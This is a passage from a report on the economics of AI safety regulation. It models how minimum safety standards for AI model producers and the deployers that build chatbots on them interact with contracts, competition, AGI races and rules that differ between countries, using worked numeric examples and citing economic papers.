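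Total spending would be lower if the producer collected 64 units, which would add 8 and leave each agency to supply 1. The producer would spend 48 more and the agencies together would spend 64 less. But the producer would get only half of the agencies' savings, or 32, so it collects fewer units. The chatbots are equally safe in both cases. Because the producer underinvests, four agencies each pay for work that it could have done once.

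An upstream floor of 64 would correct this. The producer would lose 16 and the agencies would gain 32, saving the industry 16 in total. Final safety would stay at 9, because the agencies would reduce their own work enough to offset the producer's increase. Only an upstream floor above 81 would make the chatbots safer. A floor of 100 would raise safety to 10 and leave the producer about 37 worse off than with no rule. If the producer was earning less than that without the rule, it would leave the market and the agencies would lose the model.

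A downstream floor of 9 or less changes nothing. A floor of 12 makes each agency add 8 units instead of 5, while the producer still collects 16. If the floor is too strict, the agencies may stop using the model. Tsoy proves that neither kind of floor ever lowers safety while the firms stay in the market.

The two models therefore also differ on the effect of upstream floors. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, any binding upstream floor makes the product safer, whereas in Tsoy's model a moderate one only changes who does the safety work.

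### Why weak floors don't backfire in this model

The two models differ in several ways at once:

| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers | One | Two or more competitors |
| Deployer's cost of extra safety | Each unit costs more than the last | Each unit costs the same |
| Benefit of extra safety | Higher revenue, the same for each unit | Lower accident costs, less for each unit |
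| Who bears accident costs | No separate accident costs | Deployers |
| How the producer earns money | Share of revenue, agreed before anyone invests | Fee, negotiated after the producer invests |

According to Tsoy, the backfiring occurs because Laufer and colleagues use quadratic costs and don't directly model competition and bargaining. Tsoy doesn't test these explanations separately, but changing one feature at a time could do so.

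Competition does not explain the difference. With only one deployer in Tsoy's model, that firm still adds data until it reaches its target, and a floor below the target still has no effect. In the other game, a floor can still backfire when a second deployer competes. Suppose two deployers split revenue equally with the producer, and each gains 0.2 in revenue for every unit by which its product is safer than its rival's. Without a floor, the producer invests 0.5, each deployer adds 0.3 and final safety is 0.8. With a downstream floor of 0.79, the producer cuts its investment to about 0.16 and final safety falls to 0.79.

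The cost of safety affects what a legal floor does. Tsoy's deployers buy safety at a constant price, so if the producer does less, they make up the whole difference without any law. A floor below their target therefore gives the producer nothing more to exploit. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the deployer makes up for the producer's cuts only because the floor forces it to. Tsoy shows that the results hold under many other assumptions about how accidents fall with more data, but always with data at a constant price. That assumption fits a deployer that can hire more testers at the same wage, while rising costs better fit one that has used up its best data and must look for rarer faults.

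Who bears the accident costs seems to matter less. In an extension, Tsoy moves part of the existing liability from the deployers to the producer. Investment and profits stay the same because the producer raises its fees to cover the liability. But this extension also lets the firms bargain over how much safety data the deployer adds, so it assumes the kind of contract that Laufer and colleagues rule out.

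### How the contract affects safety

Whether a weak floor backfires can also depend on the contract alone. The table below uses the same costs and revenue as the single-deployer game in the previous section and changes only how the producer is paid.

| Contract | Producer invests | Deployer adds | Final safety | Effect of a weak downstream floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of revenue, agreed in advance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Backfires between 0.375 and 0.5 |
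| Fixed fee, agreed in advance | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| Fixed fee, negotiated after the producer invests, with gains split equally | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | None |

A fixed fee lets the deployer keep all the extra revenue from its own safety work, so it does more of that work. If the firms agree on the fee in advance, the producer gets the same amount for a good model as for a bad one and invests nothing. If they negotiate after the model is built, a safer model earns a higher fee. A legal safety floor then strengthens the producer's incentive, because a model that is expensive to bring up to the floor is worth less to the deployer. Under a revenue share, the deployer alone pays for that extra work.

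A price per use, agreed in advance, works much like a revenue share if customers use a safer product more. For fees negotiated after the producer invests, Tsoy compares a price per token, the small unit of text by which producers measure use, with a fixed sum on top of the cost of running the model. The price per token makes every sale more expensive for the deployer, so the deployer is less competitive and is willing to pay less. If γ and ρ are both 0.5 and the deployers are still adding data of their own, the producer collects 12% less safety data under a price per token than under a fixed sum when there are two deployers, and 34% less when there are ten.

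A small deployer such as the Berlin company may have to accept a list price. A list price can still reward the producer for safety if the producer sets it after building the model and customers can tell how safe the model is. If customers can't tell, the producer has little reason to invest in safety, and the protection against backfiring disappears.

The producer may also change its price in response to a rule. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a producer that expects a rival to enter the market later. The producer may charge a low fee at first so that its one deployer gains experience with the model and finds it harder to switch. A law that forces the producer to be fully open about its model makes switching easier, so the producer gives up on keeping the deployer and charges a high fee while it can. With the values used in the paper's charts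 and a strong effect of experience, the fee rises fivefold, the deployer's early work on adapting the model falls by about 40%, and total welfare falls by about 3%. The law is about openness, not safety, but the example shows that a regulator cannot assume fees will stay the same after a new rule.

### Competition on price and competition on quality

The effect of competition also depends on what the deployers compete over. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one producer and two deployers, such as two companies selling legal assistants built on the producer's model. The producer charges one price for fine-tuning and another for each use of the finished product. The deployers choose how much data to use for fine-tuning, which determines quality, and then set their own prices.

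Qian and colleagues examine three policies. A government can strengthen price competition, for instance by banning hidden fees. It can strengthen competition on quality by making quality easier to judge, as when the US Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay for advertising its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". Or it can subsidise the computing power used for fine-tuning. Beijing, for example, covers up to 30% of companies' computing costs, and Shenzhen up to 50%.

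| Policy | Consumers | Producer | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More price competition | Gain if computing or data preparation is expensive; otherwise lose | Loses if quality competition is already intense; otherwise gains | May gain |
| More quality competition | Always gain | Always gains | Always lose |
| Computing subsidy | Always gain, but by more than the subsidy costs only if computing and data preparation are cheap and the rate is moderate | Always gains | Lose if computing is expensive; otherwise gain |

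Price competition can hurt consumers because lower prices reduce what a deployer earns from better quality, so it uses less data. The producer responds by charging less for fine-tuning, which encourages deployers to use more data. When computing and data preparation are cheap, the first effect is stronger, and consumers lose more from lower quality than they gain from lower prices. (Parts of the paper's policy discussion reverse the high-cost and low-cost cases, but its propositions and conclusion support this version.) As computing gets cheaper, policies that promote price competition therefore become more likely to harm consumers, and subsidies become more likely to be worth their cost.

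Deployers can gain from price competition if the producer cuts its charges enough, but they always lose from competition on quality. They spend more on data while the producer raises its fine-tuning price. The Berlin company might therefore oppose a rule that made chatbots easier to compare, even though its patients would benefit.

Qian and colleagues do not model safety floors, and their results apply to safety only where customers can see and value it. Publishing how often medical chatbots give wrong doses could make their deployers compete on safety, but publishing how well the chatbots resist misuse probably would not. In Tsoy's model, deployers invest in safety even when customers can't see it, but only because accidents cost them money. Neither kind of competition prevents injuries that victims can't trace to the chatbot and that nobody hears about.

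### One floor for all uses, or one per sector?

The same model may serve medicine, where customers pay a lot for safety, and travel, where they pay less. A single minimum safety standard for deployers can then make one product safer and the other less safe.

Suppose one producer supplies a medical deployer and a travel deployer that don't compete with each other. The costs and the equal revenue split come from the game by Laufer and colleagues, but a unit of safety brings in revenue of 1.5 in medicine and 0.5 in travel. Without a floor, the producer invests 0.5, and final safety is 0.875 in medicine and 0.625 in travel.

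| Downstream floors | Producer invests | Medical chatbot | Travel chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 for both | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 for medicine, 0.8 for travel | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The common floor is strict for travel but weak for medicine. The producer cuts its investment as far as it can without losing the travel deployer, and the medical chatbot gets worse. Separate floors avoid this because the regulator can set each one above the safety its sector already has. Adding an upstream floor can also help. Laufer and colleagues find that it removes the backfiring in an earlier version of their three-field example.

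With Tsoy's costs, a common floor would have no effect where safety matters most, because deployers in those sectors already aim higher. This is a bigger danger than the floor backfiring. A floor strict enough for medicine could also make the model too expensive for travel agencies to use.

Research on how quickly firms should adopt risky technologies also supports rules that differ somewhat between sectors. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which society gradually learns how dangerous a new technology is and firms ignore part of the damage they cause. They find that applying the same regulation to every sector helps but is generally not enough to reach the best outcome. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors could do better. The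 model is about the speed of adoption, so it supports sector-specific rules in general but does not show how high a safety floor should be.

EU law already combines the two approaches, with general duties for producers and stricter requirements for listed uses such as hiring. The general duties suit faults that threaten every sector, such as a poorly protected model, while the stricter requirements suit faults that matter in only one, such as a wrong dose. But to apply sector floors, a regulator must know how safe products in each sector already are and decide which sector a product belongs to. A travel chatbot that also answers questions about vaccines and malaria tablets could fall under the medical floor, the travel floor or both.

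## What changes when several producers compete?

When several producers offer similar AI models, a deployer can demand better terms or switch. This bargaining power narrows the range of weak minimum safety standards that backfire, and it can make AI models safer if deployers can judge safety before they buy. But the producers of the most advanced AI models also race to be first, and in most theoretical models of that race, adding competitors increases the danger.

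### A smaller revenue share for the producer

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the simplest effect of competition between producers would be to lower δ, the producer's share of revenue. Their paper doesn't calculate how this changes the harmful range, but the answer follows from its profit formulas. With all parameters at 1 and no floor, the producer invests δ/2 and the deployer adds (1 − δ)/2. Final safety is therefore 0.5 however revenue is split, and the producer earns δ/2 − δ²/4.

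Now add a downstream floor θ_D just below 0.5. If δ is at most 0.5, the deployer can afford to reach this floor alone, so a producer that invests nothing earns δθ_D. Investing nothing is the better choice when

δθ_D > δ/2 − δ²/4, or θ_D > 0.5 − δ/4

The floor therefore reduces safety when it is set between 0.5 − δ/4 and 0.5. If competition cuts δ from 0.5 to 0.1, this range shrinks from 0.375–0.5 to 0.475–0.5, and the largest possible loss of safety falls from 25% to 5%.

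Even without a floor, the smaller share of revenue cuts the producer's own investment in safety from 0.25 to 0.05. The deployer makes up the difference only because safety work costs both firms the same. If the producer could do it at half the deployer's cost, final safety would fall from 0.75 to 0.55. Protections that only the producer can provide, such as guarding the model's weights, get weaker in either case. The smaller share also makes the producer leave the market at a lower upstream floor. With one deployer and half the revenue, it stays under a floor of up to about 0.68, but with a tenth of the revenue it leaves if the floor is above 0.27.

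### Bidding for customers

The single-producer calculation leaves out the risk of losing customers. Suppose two identical producers each offer the deployer a revenue share and a level of model safety. The deployer can check the safety level, and only the winner pays for the safety work. Each producer improves its offer until the winner would make no profit. With the same costs and revenue as before, the winner takes about 24% of the revenue and raises its model's safety to 0.44. The deployer adds 0.38, so the finished product reaches about 0.82, compared with 0.5 under a single producer. A downstream safety floor of 0.49 has no effect, because a producer that cut its safety work would lose the deal.

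This supports Laufer and colleagues' suggestion that competition between producers could reduce backfiring, but the effect depends on whether the deployer can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. If it can't, the producers compete only on the revenue share, which falls towards zero and reduces the producer's safety work.

Tsoy sketches an extension with several producers and finds that competition changes fees but not safety. Each producer first matches with some deployers, perhaps at random. When they negotiate the fee, a deployer can threaten to switch producers instead of giving up AI altogether. This threat lowers the fee by an amount that doesn't depend on how much safety data the current producer collects, so it doesn't change the producer's incentive to collect more. The extension also needs switching to be difficult, for example because deployers have already spent money on software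 built around one model. Otherwise, the producers would undercut each other until none could cover its costs.

The result holds only if each producer keeps the same number of deployers. In the earlier example of four travel agencies, one producer collected 16 units of data and each agency added 5. If two producers serve two agencies each, Tsoy's formula gives 4 units per producer, and each agency adds 7. The chatbots are as safe as before, but the industry's spending on safety rises from 96 to 120 because the two producers duplicate work and the agencies add more data themselves.

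A free open-weight model, which anyone can download, also gives deployers a better alternative and lowers fees. According to Tsoy, this doesn't change the safety investment of deployers that stay with the paid model. A deployer that switches to the open model has to reach its target with its own data, so it loses any extra safety that a paid producer serving many customers would provide.

### Why a floor can make the better firm improve too

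Economists have long studied minimum quality standards, which are legal floors for competing producers, in other industries. In the usual model, one firm sells a better version of a product and another sells a worse one. All customers agree on which is better but differ in how much they will pay for quality. Each firm first chooses its quality and pays a fixed cost for it, such as research spending, and then competes for customers. The model fits AI producers fairly well because much of their safety spending comes before the first sale.

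Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, finds that a quality floor improves both firms' products, even if the better firm already meets it. The floor forces the worse firm to improve, which makes the two products more alike and increases price competition. The better firm raises its own quality to escape some of this pressure, but it can't restore the whole quality gap, so prices fall relative to quality and every consumer gains.

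The firm with the better product can respond only slightly to a quality floor. Suppose quality q costs a firm q²/2, and the amount customers will pay for a unit of quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a floor, the firms choose qualities of about 0.253 and 0.048. A floor of 0.06 raises the worse product's quality by about a quarter and the better one's by less than 1%, while the better product's price falls by nearly 4%. Crampes and Hollander (1995) find that a mild floor also raises both qualities when higher quality makes each unit more expensive to produce.

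A third firm can reverse the result. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, explains how this happens in Scarpa's (1998) model, where three firms compete on price. The minimum standard raises the lowest quality, and the middle firm improves to stay ahead. The top firm then faces closer competition and earns less from its expensive high quality, so it lowers that quality, and average quality falls.

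The results also depend on whether firms compete by setting prices or quantities. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, finds that a mild quality floor always lowers total welfare when two firms compete on quantity. According to *A dynamic perspective on minimum quality standards under Cournot competition* (2011), consumers as a group still gain, but some stop buying, and the firms lose more than consumers gain. Pezzino extends this to three firms.

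| Firms and type of competition | Response to a mild floor | Average quality | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, on price | Better firm improves | Rises | Rises if the floor is well chosen |
| Three, on price | Middle firm improves, top firm cuts back | Falls | Falls |
| Two, on quantity | Better firm improves | Rises | Falls |
| Three, on quantity | Top firm improves slightly, middle firm cuts back | Rises | Falls if all firms are domestic |

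AI producers publish prices, which suggests they compete on price, but a chip shortage can limit how much each can sell and make quantity more important. Their models also differ in more than overall quality, since one may write better code and another better prose. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* finds that when products differ in quality and also appeal to different tastes, the higher-quality firm may respond to a minimum standard by lowering its quality, and average quality may fall.

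The welfare losses in the table exclude effects on people who don't buy the product. Ronnen notes that benefits to others strengthen the case for a floor and gives safety products as an example. If a safer model also protects people who don't buy it, a floor could be worthwhile even where firms lose more than their customers gain. Pezzino adds that the effect on a country's welfare may reverse when some firms are foreign, because a government that counts only domestic profits ignores part of the industry's loss.

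When enforcement is weak and some low-quality firms ignore a minimum quality standard, the standard can widen the quality gap and hurt some consumers (Chen and Serfes, 2011, *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability*). In a model by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, a leading firm that commits to a quality level before the regulator acts can induce the regulator to set a weaker standard. This may be a danger for states such as California and New York, which based their laws on safety frameworks that companies had already published.

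### Racing to be first

Unlike quality-standard models, models of an AI race include a prize for arriving first, and safety work slows firms down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an early version by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) in which each firm chooses its level of safety. A firm that cuts safety improves its chance of winning and encourages its rivals to do the same. This pressure is weaker when firms differ more in ability, because a strong firm can stay ahead without giving up as much safety.

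*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

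Above a critical number of competing firms, they keep racing to build AGI even when the winner should expect a loss. Suppose three firms compete for a prize worth 100, which the winner gets only if there is no catastrophe. In a catastrophe, every firm loses 80, including any that dropped out. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, even a firm certain to win should expect to lose 8. Everyone would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that drops out alone should expect to lose 48 because its rivals carry on, whereas a firm that stays in with a one-in-three chance of winning should expect to lose about 35. The numbers are invented and the example assumes a fixed chance of catastrophe, but it shows why a company could warn about AGI, ask for regulation and still try to build it first.

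The critical number also matters for policies that limit computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, this may still make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each firm can spend more on both safety and speed, but it makes AGI more dangerous in a crowded race. A limit on computing power could therefore help in a crowded market and do harm in a concentrated one. The summary also describes a government project that puts safety first as another way to reduce risk, partly because it would encourage private competitors to be more cautious.

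In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a model to estimate the effect of racing during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies each put half of their computing power into making models more capable and get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on that research, chosen to serve their joint interests, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. These figures depend on an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts.

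A safety floor reduces the risk much less in this model. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. The companies would do more safety work, but each would still gain as much from moving faster. Gan makes the same point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

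In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder if the industry's total risk at a given level of research stays the same. If each new company adds its own risk, the others may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. UChicago Harris reports on another race model, in which a company that can convincingly commit to moving slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit requires a rule that binds every company.

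### When firms can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two racing firms would stop voluntarily. Each firm advances until it stops for good, then keeps earning money from what it has already built. Only the more advanced firm's progress creates new risk. A firm left racing alone stops when the percentage gain in profit from its next step would be smaller than the chance that the step causes disaster. For example, it stops if another month of work would raise profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of ending them forever.

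If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by this point, because each knows the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Requiring firms to disclose their progress could therefore reduce risk without setting any minimum level of safety.

Firms also need to trust each other. If each thinks its rival is probably reckless and will never stop, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster disclosure can make things worse before it makes them better, because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

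### When regulating a race does harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) find in *To regulate or not* that regulation helps only in some races. In their model, developers compete in pairs, either follow safety precautions or ignore them, and over time copy the strategies that earn more. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out its gains. When the final prize is close and much larger than the earnings along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds.

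If both developers are unsafe, they reach the prize s times as fast but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p_r. Both do better by being safe if s(1 − p_r) < 1, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. Counting both kinds of opponent equally, the reward for being unsafe is three times as large as before, so safe behaviour spreads only if

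p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 50% faster, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers earn more by taking the risk, so a rule that forces them to be safe reduces their gains. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being safe but end up unsafe, so regulation helps. Above 78%, the danger is enough to make them careful without a rule.

Neither threshold depends on the chance of being caught, because a developer that is caught loses only one round's earnings, which hardly matter next to the prize. A small fine would have little effect for the same reason. In a long race, where regular earnings matter more than the final prize, detection does discourage unsafe behaviour. Han and colleagues also find that more risk-taking is beneficial in some long races.

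The case against regulation at low risk is based only on the developers' gains. If each disaster also did outsiders as much harm as the developer stood to win, the lower threshold would fall from 33% to about 17%, and regulation would help in more races.

### Which models fit frontier AI?

Quality-standard models suit faults that customers notice and will pay to avoid, such as wrong doses. For these faults, a minimum standard works through prices and product differences, and whether the best AI models improve depends on how many producers there are and how they compete. Race models fit catastrophic risks better, because a catastrophe could hurt every producer, including the careful ones. They are therefore the better guide to the frontier laws in California and New York.

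The main weakness of AI race models is that most assume the first company to reach some milestone gains a large and lasting advantage. If rivals can catch up within months, being first is worth less and companies have less reason to cut safety. Gan finds that in an ideal version of open source, where every company publishes its discoveries at once, companies slow to the pace they would choose together, because nobody can get ahead. Real open-source releases are later and less complete than this.

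Public statements suggest that company leaders see themselves in a race of this kind. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause. Company leaders have commercial reasons to say this, but their statements match what the race models would predict.

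### Do safety duties keep small producers out?

Many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. If a law cost every producer €5 million a year, a producer with €20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it on compliance, while one with €50 million would spend 10%. The same advantage of scale appears in Laufer and colleagues' game. A producer that receives a tenth of the revenue from its only deployer can meet an upstream floor of up to 0.27 without losing money. With the same share from ten deployers in separate markets, it can meet a floor of about 1.34, because it earns revenue from all ten for work it does once.

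An established producer might even use a rule against its rivals. Lambertini and Scarpa (1999), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Predatory Behaviour*, show that a minimum quality standard can let one firm drive another out of the market.

Safety demands can also help newcomers. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Safety versus performance*, model a market in which a producer can enter only if its model is safe enough compared with others. They find that a newcomer may need much less data to enter than the established company has. The public watches a famous company more closely, so that company must give up more performance for safety, which makes it easier for a smaller rival to compete. A law that held every company to the same strict safety standard would remove this advantage.

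Lawmakers usually address the concern about small producers by exempting them. In California and New York, most start-ups fall below the computing threshold, so the laws don't apply to them, and the heavier duties also depend on revenue. The EU's basic duties apply from a much lower threshold and cover many more producers.

An exemption doesn't protect a small producer from the effects of rules on its customers. If the Berlin company must meet a strict downstream floor, it will prefer a model that already comes with tests and documentation, which a large producer can supply more easily. A revenue threshold can also miss a well-funded laboratory, which could train one of the world's most capable models before it sells anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends on the most advanced technology rather than on revenue, which is a reason to base thresholds on computing power or tested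 abilities.

More producers can mean lower fees for deployers and better models for patients, which is the usual argument for helping newcomers. But in the race models, another company at the frontier can also make everyone race harder. An exemption for producers well behind the leaders brings most of the benefits of competition with little of this risk.

### Producers that specialise

Laufer and colleagues raise the possibility that producers could specialise by sector. This would stop a lax sector's floor from affecting a strict one, but it would also divide the money available for safety.

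The table compares two such specialists with the earlier example, in which one producer served both medicine and travel. Costs, revenues and the equal split stay the same.

| Producers and floor | Medical chatbot | Travel chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| One producer, no floor | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Two specialists, no floor | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One producer, downstream floor of 0.8 for both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two specialists, downstream floor of 0.8 for both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

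Without a floor, both chatbots are less safe when each sector has its own specialist producer than when one producer serves both, because a specialist recovers the cost of its safety work from only one sector. With the common floor, final safety is the same under either arrangement. The floor therefore makes the medical chatbot safer if there are specialists and less safe if one producer serves both sectors, so a regulator needs to know who supplies each sector to tell whether a floor is weak.

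Specialist producers may make up for their smaller scale with better-suited data. In Tsoy's model, 16 units of general data add 4 to a chatbot's safety if the exponent ρ is 0.5. If a medical producer's data suited its customers well enough to raise ρ to 0.75, 16 units of that data would add 8.

None of this helps with risks that cross sectors. A hospital that chooses a producer that is careful about safety can still suffer a cyberattack by someone using a less careful producer's model.

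## What happens when one model is sold under two safety standards?

When a producer sells one model in two countries, a safety rule in either country can change the product in both. A minimum standard for the model makes both countries' products safer, unless it is so strict that the producer leaves. A minimum standard for the finished product can make the country that adopts it safer and the other country less safe, because the producer cuts safety work that both countries rely on.

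For the two-market calculations below, this report extends the single-jurisdiction, safety-only game by Laufer and colleagues. The June 2025 revision of their paper lets one producer earn revenue from several deployers while paying for its model only once. The extension puts the deployers in different countries, gives each country its own floors and lets the producer leave either country.

### Two markets without a rule

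Suppose a producer's model serves market A and market B, with one deployer in each. The firms split revenue equally, and all the other parameters are 1. If β₀ is the safety of the model and β_A and β_B are the safety of the finished products, the profits are:

Producer's profit = 0.5(β_A + β_B) − β₀²

Deployer's profit in A = 0.5β_A − (β_A − β₀)², and likewise in B

Without floors, each deployer adds 0.25, as it did in the one-market game. The producer invests 0.5 instead of 0.25, because each unit of safety in the model now earns revenue in two markets. Both products reach a safety level of 0.75. The producer earns 0.5 and each deployer earns 0.3125.

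### When only A sets a downstream floor

Now suppose A requires a minimum level of safety in the finished product, while B has no rule. The effect depends on how strict A's minimum is.

| Downstream floor in A | Producer's model | Safety in A | Safety in B | Producer's profit | Profit of A's deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.313 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.538 | 0.148 |
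| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.638 | 0.028 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 0.790 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | No product | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0 |

A floor below 0.625 changes nothing. Above 0.625, the producer earns more by leaving A's deployer to bring the model up to the floor. When A's deployer does just enough to meet the floor, the producer's revenue in A is half the floor, regardless of the model's quality. Only its revenue in B depends on that quality, so the producer invests 0.25, as it would if B were its only market. Its profit is then half the floor plus 0.1875, which exceeds its unregulated profit of 0.5 when the floor is above 0.625.

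A safety floor between 0.625 and 0.75 makes both markets less safe. Safety falls by at most a sixth in A and by a third in B. B loses more because its deployer isn't required to make up for the weaker model. The producer would make the model even less safe if it sold only in A, so B's customers partly protect A.

When A's floor is above 0.75, A's product is safer than it was without a rule, but B's stays at 0.5. An official in A who tested only the chatbots on sale there would conclude that the rule had worked. With a floor of 0.9, average safety across the two markets is 0.7, down from 0.75. The average doesn't return to 0.75 until A's floor reaches about 0.97.

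B's product starts to improve when A's deployer runs out of profit. From the formulas of Laufer and colleagues, a deployer facing a floor θ stays in the market only if

β₀ ≥ θ − √(θ/2)

This minimum reaches 0.25, the amount the producer is already investing, when the floor is about 0.93. Any stricter floor forces the producer to improve the model or lose A's deployer. At a floor of about 1.31, investment in the model returns to 0.5 and the safety of B's product to 0.75, their levels without a rule. Between about 1.31 and 2.47, both markets are safer than without a rule.

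When A's safety floor is 2.47, the producer needs a model with a safety of 1.36 to keep A's deployer in business. That model costs about 1.86 and brings in about 2.04, for a profit of 0.1875, which the producer could also earn by serving only B with a much cheaper model. If the floor is stricter, the producer stops serving A. A's patients then have no chatbot, and the safety of B's product drops from 1.61 to 0.5.

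These figures assume a separate deployer in each market. If the Berlin company from the earlier example sells the same finished chatbot in Germany and New York and pays for its safety work once, the chatbot reaches a safety of 1 without regulation. A German downstream floor between 0.75 and 1 then makes it less safe in both places, while a floor somewhat above 1 makes it safer in both. The floor cannot make the chatbot safer in Germany but less safe in New York, because both get the same product. This applies only to safety work that is useful in both places, which excludes work such as compiling a list of German emergency numbers.

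### When A regulates the model

An upstream floor has a simpler effect. If A alone requires the model to reach a safety level of 0.6, the producer raises the model's level from 0.5 to 0.6. Each deployer still adds 0.25, so both products reach 0.85. The producer's profit falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and each deployer's rises from 0.3125 to 0.3625.

A can then add a downstream floor of 0.9. Its own product rises to 0.9, B's stays at 0.85, and every firm earns more than it did with no rule:

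| Rules in A | Safety in A | Safety in B | Producer's profit | A's deployer | B's deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Upstream floor of 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.490 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| Upstream floor of 0.6 and downstream floor of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.515 | 0.360 | 0.363 |

When A used the same downstream floor of 0.9 without an upstream floor, it cut B's safety to 0.5. The upstream floor prevents this by stopping the producer from withdrawing its own work. B's deployer ends up slightly better off than A's, although B has no rule of its own.

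B can also protect itself by setting an upstream floor. Suppose A sets only a downstream floor of 0.7, and B responds with an upstream floor of 0.5, the level the producer would choose in an unregulated market. To keep selling in B, the producer has to leave the model at 0.5, and both products stay at 0.75. Giving up B would cut its profit to about 0.34, so it complies. The EU's duties for producers could protect other jurisdictions in a similar way. If an American state adopted a weak downstream floor, a producer that sold the same model in Europe would still have to meet the European requirements. The amount of protection would depend on how demanding those requirements were in practice.

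An upstream floor can also be too strict. At a floor of about 1.06, the producer again earns only 0.1875 from serving both markets, so it leaves A if the floor is any higher. B gains from A's strictness until the producer leaves. B's product then falls from 1.31 to 0.5, which is lower than before A had a rule.

The producer leaves this early because it can still sell in market B. If both markets set the same upstream floor, it would stay until the floor reached about 1.21.

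### When both markets agree on a weak floor

In this example, two countries with the same downstream floor are at least as safe as one country acting alone at some floors, but less safe at others.

| Downstream floor | Safety if only A adopts it | Safety if both adopt it | Producer's model if both adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 in A, 0.75 in B | 0.60 in both | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 in A, 0.50 in B | 0.70 in both | 0.11 |
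| 0.9 | 0.90 in A, 0.50 in B | 0.90 in both | 0.23 |

A safety floor of 0.6 is harmless if only A adopts it, because the producer still has a reason to invest in safety for B's customers. If B adopts it too, the producer loses that reason and cuts its model's safety almost to zero, and both deployers have to make up the difference. Floors from 0.625 to 0.75 backfire when A adopts them alone, and that range widens to 0.5–0.75 when B adopts them too.

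For floors above 0.625, the agreement helps B, whose deployer must now meet the floor as well. But the producer's own work is still far below its unregulated level of 0.5, so any protection that only the producer can provide gets weaker. Two governments that want a common downstream floor could avoid both problems by agreeing on an upstream floor at the same time.

A badly chosen common standard can do harm for other reasons too. Sheldon and Roe, in *Vertical product differentiation and credence goods*, study products whose quality buyers can't check and must judge by an official label. If two countries adopt a common label with a single pass mark and set it too high or too low, better products disappear from the market. Buyers learn only that a product passed, so a firm that goes well beyond the mark can't charge for the difference. Safety certificates for chatbots could have this problem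 if they reported only a pass or a fail.

### A rival that sells only in B

Competition from producers that A's rule doesn't reach also limits how strict A can be. Suppose a rival sells only in B and takes half of the first producer's revenue there. The upstream floor at which the first producer leaves A then falls from about 1.06 to 0.875.

The rival reduces the profit from serving both markets by more than it reduces the profit from serving B alone, which falls from 0.1875 to about 0.078. With an upstream floor of 1, the producer earned 0.25 by staying in A when it had no rival in B, which was better than leaving. With the rival, it would lose 0.0625 by staying, because a safer model costs the same to build as before but earns less in B.

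The rival also lowers safety where there is no rule. The first producer's unregulated investment falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the safety of A's product falls from 0.75 to 0.625, even though the rival sells nothing in A.

The example assumes that the rival's share stays at half, however safe each model is. If customers in B can recognise a safer model, the producer that meets A's floor may win some of them back, and A can then set a stricter floor. If customers in B compare only price and speed, complying with A's rule may drive them to the rival.

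### Why the producer doesn't sell two versions

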